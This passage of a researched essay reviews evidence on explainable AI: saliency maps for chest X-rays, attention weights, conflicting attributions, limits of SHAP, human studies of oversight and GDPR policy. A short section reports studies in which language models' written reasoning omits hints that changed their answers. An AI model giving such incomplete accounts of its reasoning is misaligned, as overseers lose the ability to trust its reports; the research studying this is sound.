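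Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on public collections of X-rays in which the diseased areas were already marked. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 if a map picks out every diseased pixel and no others. They compared the maps with networks trained specifically to locate the disease and with a much cruder baseline, a single "average mask" made by averaging the marked areas of earlier patients. Because the mask is the same for everyone, it contains no information about the patient being examined.

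| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that did significantly better than the average mask. Google Cloud advises against using XRAI on X-rays and recommends integrated gradients instead, but integrated gradients did significantly worse than the average mask at locating collapsed lungs. However, XRAI failed the randomisation test for both conditions. It was among the methods whose maps changed too little when the researchers scrambled the network, which shows that the method that locates disease best can still be unfaithful to the model.

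Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average structural similarity for collapsed lungs ranged from 0.176 to 0.643, depending on the method. Two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. Low repeatability would worry a hospital that updates its software, but it doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful. Two networks can be equally accurate while relying on different evidence, and faithful maps would then differ.

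Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew their own to show how well people agree. The best combination of method and network, which used Grad-CAM, was on average 26.6% worse than the second group at matching the reference outlines. It was 29.4% worse on a more lenient measure, based only on whether the single most important point falls inside the outline.

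The averages combine very different results. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions, which are often small, but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The network detected support devices such as tubes very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the brightest point of its map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues suspected that low resolution was part of the cause, because Grad-CAM produces a 14-by-14 grid that the software then stretches over an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

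Neither study measured faithfulness. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network could learn to associate the tube with the condition, and a faithful map would then highlight the tube. Since much of the tube lies outside the diseased area, the map would get a bad localisation score even though it described the network correctly. Saporta and colleagues make the same point with hypothetical models. A poor score can mean that a good map has exposed a bad model or that a bad map has misrepresented a good one, and the score alone does not show which has happened. They call rejecting a good model because of a bad map "our nightmare scenario".

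They still had grounds to warn hospitals. According to Saporta and colleagues, many large vendors of chest X-ray software use localisation methods to show where the disease is, and researchers and companies commonly apply saliency methods to networks that were never trained on outlines of the disease. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease if the user wants to know where it is. DeepMind had taken a similar approach with eye scans.

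*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study by Saporta and colleagues in October 2022, and Harvard Medical School put the disappointing result in the headline of its announcement. *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reported that the maps might not be ready for use. It also said that the maps mark the parts of a picture that "influenced the AI model's interpretation". That description is correct only if the maps are faithful to the model, but the researchers had said that they could not tell whether the model or the map was at fault.

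### Are attention weights an explanation?

Attention weights were more plausible than saliency maps as faithful explanations, because they are part of the model's computation. A network that gives the word "waste" most of the weight in a film review uses that weight in its next step. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if this makes "waste" responsible for the output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different output.

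Jain and Wallace ranked the words in each text by attention and by gradients, which measure how much the output responds to each word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Their main networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a text word by word and carry information along. For these networks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. When Jain and Wallace measured importance by deleting each word in turn, the range was 0.05 to 0.44. For a much simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84.

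The way a recurrent network reads a sentence probably explains much of this difference. By the time the network applies attention, the numbers stored at the position of "was" may already contain information from the nearby word "waste". A heat map assigns that position's weight to "was", but the information may have come from another word.

For their second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, they moved most of the attention from "waste" to "was", and the network's output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Someone shown the altered heat map would have concluded that "was" made the review negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

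Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison of rankings convincing but not the altered weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights for one text at a time produces behavior no trained network would show. Film reviews in their data averaged 179 words, and with that many weights to adjust, it is easy to find a combination that gives the same output. They added that attention may be *an* explanation without being the only one.

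"Attention is not not Explanation" (2019) also tested whether the networks needed attention, by giving every word the same weight. When the task was sorting news into world and business stories, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The paper dropped this dataset and a similar one, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". When the task was recognising patients with diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention mattered more.

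"Attention is not not Explanation" gave its best evidence that attention weights are meaningful by reusing them in a different network. This simpler network processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with fixed weights from the original recurrent network. The original network had evidently learned which words were useful, in a way that also helped the simpler one.

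Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained entire networks to give the same outputs as the original while using attention as differently as possible. This was a fairer version of the altered-weights test, and it partly supported Jain and Wallace. For film reviews, one such network had clearly different attention but an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. However, the attention weights from these networks usually worked badly in the simple network, which scored only 0.503 with them on the diabetes task.

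The two papers disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that these networks should make people cautious about treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. Jain and Wallace had limited their strongest conclusion to recurrent networks. Neither paper tested the much larger networks behind today's chatbots, so the results don't directly apply to attention maps from those networks.

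### Disagreement between methods

Feature attributions depend on a baseline and other settings, as the example of the two generators showed, so we can expect methods to disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

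The data scientists cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down. They did not care whether the scores matched, and all but one thought that scores from different methods were not comparable. One data scientist described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and against it under another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

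|top k of explanation A ∩ top k of explanation B| / k

Feature agreement is the fraction of top features that two explanations share, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position. For example, the two lists of credit reasons that Equifax's researchers published share two reasons out of four, the number of collections and the age of bankcard accounts, so their feature agreement is 0.5. Only the age of bankcard accounts has the same rank in both, so their rank agreement is 0.25. Krishna and colleagues used measures like these on four datasets, six explanation methods and eight models, and found that popular methods often disagreed on tables, text and images.

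Researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The samples were small, and all the interviewees already used these tools, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. But a bank or insurer would rely on experts like these to pick the right explanation.

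Bove and colleagues defend the methods by treating disagreement between them as a sign that "explain this prediction" is an incomplete instruction, which different methods complete differently. They are right, but the person who receives the explanation usually doesn't know which question the software answered. This ambiguity also leaves room for abuse. Researchers have shown that a model's owner can manipulate explanations to make the model look better than it is.

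*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later described a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more about them, with the developer setting the amount of disagreement. The paper leaves open whether the explanations are true. Agreement would spare data scientists from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading about the same thing.

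### When attributions do no better than guessing

In work from 2022 that *PNAS* later published, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that many attribution methods cannot reliably show what a model would do if one input changed a little. For example, a person refused credit may want to know whether a higher income would help, or a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

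Their result covers every method that meets two conditions. Completeness requires the scores φⱼ to add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Linearity applies when a model adds up separate effects, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, with no interaction between inputs. Each input's score must then equal the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, and their supporters often cite such properties as a reason to trust them.

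The problem appears even in a model with a single input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). In model A, the output equals the input, so the score is 1 and raising the input to 1.1 raises the output to 1.1. In model B, the output starts at 0, climbs to 1.5 when the input is 0.5, and then falls steadily, passing through 1 when the input is 1. The score is also 1, but raising the input to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.9. An applicant who sees a score of 1 cannot tell whether raising the input would help or hurt. If a model gave the same output at 0 and 1, the score would be zero, even if the output were very sensitive to changes near 1.

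Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen at any input, for any score and any behaviour nearby. They assume that the baseline includes values some distance from the case in question, and that the model could come from a family flexible enough to bend freely away from that case. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. Imagine a user who looks at the score and then decides whether the model's output rises or falls with the input. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's guaranteed rates of being right in each situation, counting the least favourable model. The theorem is that

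specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for any rule the user might apply to the score. Someone who ignores the score and flips a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so scores might still work well on the models people actually build. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this in two ways. For a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with *a* drawn from a bell curve, they proved that for certain baselines the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way to change an input and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of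 the tables, but no method did on images.

The result matters for published research as well as marketing. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in *Nature* by Ruishan Liu and colleagues on eligibility for cancer drug trials. Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the results. The theorem shows that the scores alone could not establish this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

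The theorem also has limits. For a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients get the direction of each input's effect right, and for a small enough change the plain gradient is correct for any smooth model. SHAP still divides the difference between a prediction and the baseline exactly as its definition requires. The theorem is also not a problem for a system like Equifax's, because its training fixes the direction of each input's effect.

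A developer can also skip the scores and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether ten pixels of a watermark matter. Under their assumptions about how abruptly the output can change, this check would never report an effect that wasn't there and would detect more than 90% of real ones. Peter Norvig had suggested a similar check in 2017. It requires access to the model.

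### Finding faults without knowing what to look for

The best defence of these methods is that they answer narrow questions exactly, and that developers have used those answers to fix real models. Google's lung cancer project is the clearest case described so far, because the explanation software showed that the model relied on marks left by doctors. Saporta and colleagues criticised heat maps as a check on individual diagnoses but agreed that researchers had used them successfully to develop and understand models. Developers don't need every explanation to be faithful, because an explanation that suggests a fault is useful if they can test it by removing the suspicious marks and retraining the model.

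This defence depends on the developer noticing the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and three colleagues tested whether explanations would alert someone to a misleading signal they did not already know about. They planted such signals in training images and confirmed that the networks relied on them. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a signal that the network was not using. The images were partly artificial, so the result may not carry over to every real fault. In Google's case, the fault was easier to find because the marks were visible and the developers were already suspicious.

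Given this and the theorem, it is reasonable to use attributions to form hypotheses about a model's faults, but they are a poor way to certify that it has none. In 2026 researchers still had no agreed measure of how faithfully an explanation matches its model.

### The written reasoning of language models

The same problem has returned with chatbots that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a pattern in a model's instructions, such as the correct option always being "(A)" in the examples, could influence its answer, and that the model could then write a plausible argument that never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested models by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned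 it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and a model can use a hint without working through any steps. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the text is more likely to be part of the computation. Written reasoning is therefore often informative, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found for models' explanations of themselves, but it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

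### Which public claims the evidence weakens

The findings bear on different promises, and some came too late for the people who made the promises to have known of them.

| Kind of public claim | Finding that weakens it | First published |
|---|---|---|
| "The heat map shows what the network looked at" | Scrambled or wrongly trained networks can produce convincing maps | 2018 |
| "The highlighted words are why the model gave this answer" | Very different attention can give the same answer | 2019 |
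| "The highlighted area is where the disease is" | Most methods did no better than one fixed mask for all patients | 2020 |
| "These are the factors behind the decision" | Popular methods often name different factors | 2022 |
| "This shows the customer what to change" | For flexible models, SHAP scores can be no better than guessing | 2022 |
| "Explanations will expose hidden bias" | Explanations often missed planted faults that the user did not know about | 2022 |

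IBM promised to break open the black box in September 2018, a month before Adebayo and colleagues released their tests, so those tests cannot show that IBM should have known better. But the promise conflicted with IBM's own description of the product. Google had less excuse, because Andrew Moore announced the end of the black-box era in November 2019, thirteen months after researchers at his own company had shown how easily a saliency map can mislead. Google Cloud's page of limitations, updated in September 2025, still states that a score shows whether the model is using a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, had disproved that claim for SHAP and integrated gradients almost three years before the update.

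## Whether the explanations helped people judge AI decisions

An explanation can match its model exactly and still not help the person reading it. Much of the publicity predicted how explanations would affect the people using them. IBM told business users they would need less help from specialists, and DARPA's slide showed a user who knew when to trust the machine. Researchers can test such predictions by giving some people an AI's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation.

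The choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose an AI is right in a share *p* of cases. Let *a* be the share of those cases in which the person also gives the right answer, and *b* the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects. The person's overall accuracy is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Human oversight depends on how often people reject the AI's wrong answers. If the AI is right 84% of the time, an explanation that raises people's acceptance of its correct answers by one percentage point can lower their rejection of its wrong answers by about five points without reducing overall accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that rejection rate can fall by 19 points. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the AI can therefore improve their average score while they catch fewer mistakes.

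### A model with nothing hidden

The cleanest experiments used no post-hoc method at all. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. In its simplest version the model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

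Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only the prices it produced. A second version used eight inputs, and again only some participants could see how it worked. Both versions gave the same rounded price for almost every flat, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. The formula was also a faithful explanation, because it was the model itself.

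People who saw the short formula were much better at predicting the model's prices. They did not follow the model any more closely on ordinary flats, although following it would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than those who could not. The published test statistics imply a gap of about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation. When the experiment was repeated with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation.

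These effects are small and would not on their own justify hiding a model from its users. But seeing how the model worked did not help people catch its errors in any of the four experiments. The short formula predicted a price of $1.19 million for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. People without a model estimated that price better than people with one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the unusual flat. They tested two simple remedies, neither of which explained the model. In the third experiment, 1,000 people recorded their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings did no worse than those who didn't. In the fourth, with 800 people, a red message told some of them that the flat was unusual. Their estimates improved, and seeing the formula no longer made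 a difference.

The researchers had found the troublesome flats by reading the formula and noticing how much it added to the price for a bathroom. People with the skill and time to look could therefore find the fault in a readable model. This supports Rudin's case for building such models, but it gives no reason to expect a user with a queue of decisions to notice the fault. The participants were members of the public who were paid a fixed fee to price flats, and loan officers or doctors might behave differently.

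### An AI about as good as its user

Several earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. Anything that persuaded people to defer to the AI would therefore have raised their scores.

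Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and roughly 100 completed the work in each condition. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an entrance test for US law schools. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually a set of words that LIME had highlighted. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, a co-author of the paper, had co-invented LIME.

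On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. That difference was not significant, and explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The overall figures combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Some participants saw phrases that a researcher had picked by hand as the most convincing, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw LIME's selections. On the beer reviews, however, 70% of the people who saw the hand-picked phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

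When the researchers coded participants' accounts of how they had used the explanations, only 5% mentioned checking the AI's reasoning. Some had used the highlights to read faster, which is a real benefit but a questionable one to rely on when the AI might be wrong.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no training. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues ran a similar test on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions and looked at chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), each clinician saw six AI predictions, three of which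 the researchers had deliberately biased.

The University of Michigan release *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas the model had used. For the biased model, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The Hospitalist, a trade publication, reported how the clinicians' accuracy changed from a baseline of 73%.

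| Model | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, which was not a significant improvement. They gave a clear warning by highlighting the bones instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the bias obvious on purpose and had expected clinicians to notice it.

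This was a web survey and no real patient depended on the answers, so clinicians may have looked less carefully than they would on a ward. It also tested only heat maps. The researchers collected their data between April 2022 and January 2023, so nobody who advertised explanations in 2018 could have known the result.

Heat maps have added little in other medical studies too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The predictions improved accuracy significantly, but adding the maps produced no significant further gain.

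### Data scientists who misread the tools

Google defended its software by saying that it served knowledgeable data scientists, not the public. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use such tools. Five had SHAP charts of a complex model, and the other six had charts of an inherently interpretable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. All 11 received a tutorial and a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

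The researchers had altered the data to imitate mistakes that data scientists encounter at work. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, so that the model's predictions jumped at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed. Only one realised that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under three names. Ten saw that a model of 1994 incomes might not work on current data, but the researchers had asked them about that directly, and they could have worked it out without a chart.

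Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and found that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying a model despite suspicious signs, even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced people were less likely to do this. Some were reassured that the tools were publicly available, apparently assuming that somebody had checked them.

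The study weakens the assumption that a technical audience will read the charts correctly. It cannot show that the charts made anyone worse at the job, because all 11 people in the group used a tool.

### When explanations reduced over-reliance

Explanations sometimes help people reject bad advice. In Bansal and colleagues' book-review task, when the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 5% higher if they saw an explanation of its answer than if they saw only its confidence. Most people could spot those errors unaided, and the researchers thought participants had seen the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. In the book-review task, 30% of participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering law questions.

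*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People also followed wrong advice less when a correct answer paid more. They were weighing the effort of checking the advice against what they could gain by checking.

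The results may conflict partly because some explanations make an AI's answer easier to check than others. A route drawn through a maze lets a person verify the answer in seconds. LIME's highlights show which words influenced the model, but the reader still has to read the review to know whether the model was right. A heat map on an X-ray has the same weakness. DARPA's programme had also found that explanations helped only on hard tasks.

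Other favourable results are harder to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, and acknowledges this limitation. It therefore measured *a*, as defined above, but not *b*. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people did better with counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to differ for the AI to change its answer, than with LIME or a similar method. The counterfactual images scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not clinicians.

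### How many papers tested explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count experiments like these. Working with a librarian, they searched Scopus, a database of research papers, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning", and found 18,254 papers.

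They then narrowed the search to papers that also used a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user test". This left 253, of which 16 were off topic. The researchers read the remaining 237 and found that 128 of them, or 54%, had tested the explanations on people. The headline figure of 0.7% comes from dividing 128 by 18,254 instead.

The 0.7% is a minimum because the calculation assumes that no paper outside the 253 included a human test, although nobody read those papers to check. The search terms also left out the common phrase "user study". The abstract by Bansal and colleagues mentions "explainable AI" and "user studies" but none of the required phrases, so the method would count their paper as having no human test, even though their experiments had 1,626 participants. The 18,254 also include papers that did not aim to help a user, such as those that use explanations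 to make scientific discoveries.

Suh and colleagues acknowledged that their search needed refining, but argued that even if it had missed nine tests out of ten, the true share would be only 7%, rather than 0.7%. They also cite smaller surveys that examined the papers themselves. One looked at 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five evaluated a method with users. Another found no such tests in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. One in five is a better figure to remember than 0.7%, but it still means most new methods came without evidence that they help anyone.

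The quality of the tests was another problem. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In many of the papers, researchers only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously bad alternative.

### Explanation or validation in medicine

In November 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that existing explainability methods were unlikely to help doctors with decisions about individual patients. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* advised against making explainability a condition for using AI in clinics.

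They argue that the reader of an explanation has to infer what the model responded to. A heat map may mark part of the lung on a pneumonia patient's X-ray, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to the cloudy patch that a radiologist would look for, the outline of the heart, or some texture that no person would notice. Doctors tend to assume that the model relied on what they would have looked for, so the map reassures them whether or not the model is sound.

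Ghassemi and her co-authors wanted developers to test models thoroughly instead, using data from the hospital where they built the model and from elsewhere. They pointed out that medicine already relies on testing for drugs. Researchers only partly understand how paracetamol works, but doctors prescribe it because trials have shown that it is safe and effective. They accepted that explanations could help developers find faults and auditors examine a system.

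Sandeep Reddy defended explainability in a reply in the same journal in 2022. A well-known case shows why validation may not be enough. Bansal and colleagues cite a model that had learned that a history of asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real in the hospital records because doctors had treated asthma patients more intensively. It would have improved the model's score in a test on similar records, but using the model to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Medical experts became suspicious because they could read the model.

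That case supports inherently interpretable models and expert review before deployment. It gives little support to heat maps at the bedside, which were the main target of the 2021 paper. The two positions are compatible if hospitals both validate a model on patients from several places and have experts inspect it. The later trial by Jabbour and her colleagues supports the 2021 paper's central point, since clinicians who saw heat maps highlighting irrelevant bones still followed the model. But a hospital that has validated a model may know it is right for 95% of patients and still have no way to tell which patients make up the other 5%.

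### Why more trust does not mean better oversight

Vendors often promised that explanations would build trust, and on average that was true. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much users trust it. The correlation doesn't measure whether the systems deserved that trust. Increased trust adds to it whether it helps people, because the model is good, or harms them, because the model is bad.

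People's trust ratings also need not match their behavior. In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the short formula reported more confidence in the model's prices than people with the hidden eight-input version, but their estimates were just as far from the model's as the other group's were. In another of the better studies in the medical imaging review, 97 clinicians gave high trust ratings to Grad-CAM heat maps, the kind that had done badly at marking small lesions on chest X-rays. The survey did not test whether the maps improved the clinicians' decisions.

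In a 2024 study by Carmichael and colleagues, optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of cases without AI, 75% when they saw the AI's diagnoses, and 68% when they also saw its maps of the eye. Yet they reported more trust in the AI when they had the maps, so measuring trust alone would have made the maps look successful. The researchers had chosen many cases in which the AI's output was ambiguous or wrong, so these figures exaggerate the harm to expect in ordinary use.

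A test of oversight has to measure both how often people reject an AI's wrong decisions and how often they accept its correct ones, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error. Few public claims about trust rested on such a test, and the claim that explanations help users catch mistakes was mostly unsupported when it was made.

By 2026, some of the field's founders were warning about explanations. David Martens and Foster Provost, who published an early method of counterfactual explanation in 2014, co-wrote *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026). It lists seven faults an explanation can have, such as being unfaithful, unstable or cherry-picked, and seven kinds of harm that can follow. In one example, a judge rejects a plea agreement because the explanation lists the defendant's criminal record and unstable employment, even though the model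 predicted a low risk of reoffending. In another, a bank tells a rejected applicant to earn more and borrow less, but withholds an equally valid explanation, which is that the model would have approved her if she were a man.

Martens and colleagues' examples are mostly invented. Nobody yet knows how often such harms occur, and they call for research to find out. They still think explanations can be vital, but they worry that explanations may create "an illusion of accountability", in which an organisation appears to have justified a decision that no one has properly examined. At present, the people who receive explanations have to judge their quality themselves. Martens and colleagues favour moving that burden to developers, who would have to tell regulators in advance how their explanations could mislead.

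## What policy documents expected explanations to do

Between 2016 and 2022, policymakers wrote more about what explanations should achieve than about how they could mislead. They expected people to use explanations to contest decisions, and professionals to use them to judge an AI's advice. They also hoped explanations would make the public trust AI.

Drafters who require explanations have to assume something about what developers can deliver, and that assumption can be wrong even though a requirement itself can't be false. Some assume that faithful explanations of black boxes already exist. Others accept that they don't, but expect developers to produce them if given a firm rule or more time. The most cautious drafters leave the question open and say what to do when nobody can explain a decision. None of the main texts of the period assumed without reservation that faithful explanations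 of deep networks already existed, though a UK government reply came close.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The legal demand for reasons came before most of the publicity about explainable AI. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and applied it from May 2018. It covers decisions that software makes about people without human involvement and that affect them significantly, such as an automatic loan refusal, though it never mentions AI. Only its articles are binding; its recitals are introductory paragraphs that clarify them. The table follows the summary in *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

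| Provision | Binding? | What a person can get |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Yes | Notice of solely automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the likely consequences |
| Article 15 | Yes | The same information on request |
| Article 22 | Yes | Where such decisions are allowed, a human's intervention and a chance to give a view and contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | No | "an explanation of the decision reached" |

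Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan. If the articles require only a general account, the bank can tell every applicant that it computes a score from income, debts and payment history and refuses anyone below a threshold. Under the recital's wording, the bank would have to tell this applicant why it refused the loan.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would in effect create a right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They thought an adequate explanation had to show at least how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that someone could find out whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that SHAP scores can do no better than guessing on such questions.

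In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the binding articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require only a general account of how a system works, which a company can give before any decision. They do not require the reasons for a particular decision, which a company can give only afterwards. The three noted that the European Parliament had wanted to put an explanation in the article itself, but the negotiators left it in the recital, which is not binding. They thought a right to explanation was worth having and suggested ways to add one.

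Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation would help much even if it existed. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people a right that they lack the time, money or expertise to use. They put more hope in measures such as impact assessments and certification, which don't depend on each affected person taking action. Better explanation software wouldn't fully answer this objection, because even a perfectly faithful explanation leaves a rejected loan applicant to find any error and challenge the bank.

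The UK regulator, the ICO, later sided with the broader view. With The Alan Turing Institute, it accepted that recitals aren't binding but held that Recital 71 shows a right to explanation to be "implicit in Articles 15 and 22", since people need the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. On the next page, they wrote that the GDPR "explicitly states" such a requirement. A compliance officer who read only that page would not have known about the dispute, which later reached the courts.

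### The House of Lords committee and "full" explanations

In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* that witnesses, including IBM, frequently said Article 22 of the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The committee itself then described this right as if it were in the article, which it is not.

Wachter had given evidence to the same committee. The committee quoted her praise for the UK's Data Protection Bill to support its view that the bill went further "towards enshrining a 'right to an explanation'". But in the quoted passage she was praising two other provisions, which would let people learn the outcome of an automated decision and ask for a new one.

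The committee itself demanded much more than the GDPR did. It held that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. It acknowledged that this was "not yet possible" for deep neural networks, but it expected someone to find a way. It said developers might have to delay some uses "until alternative solutions are found".

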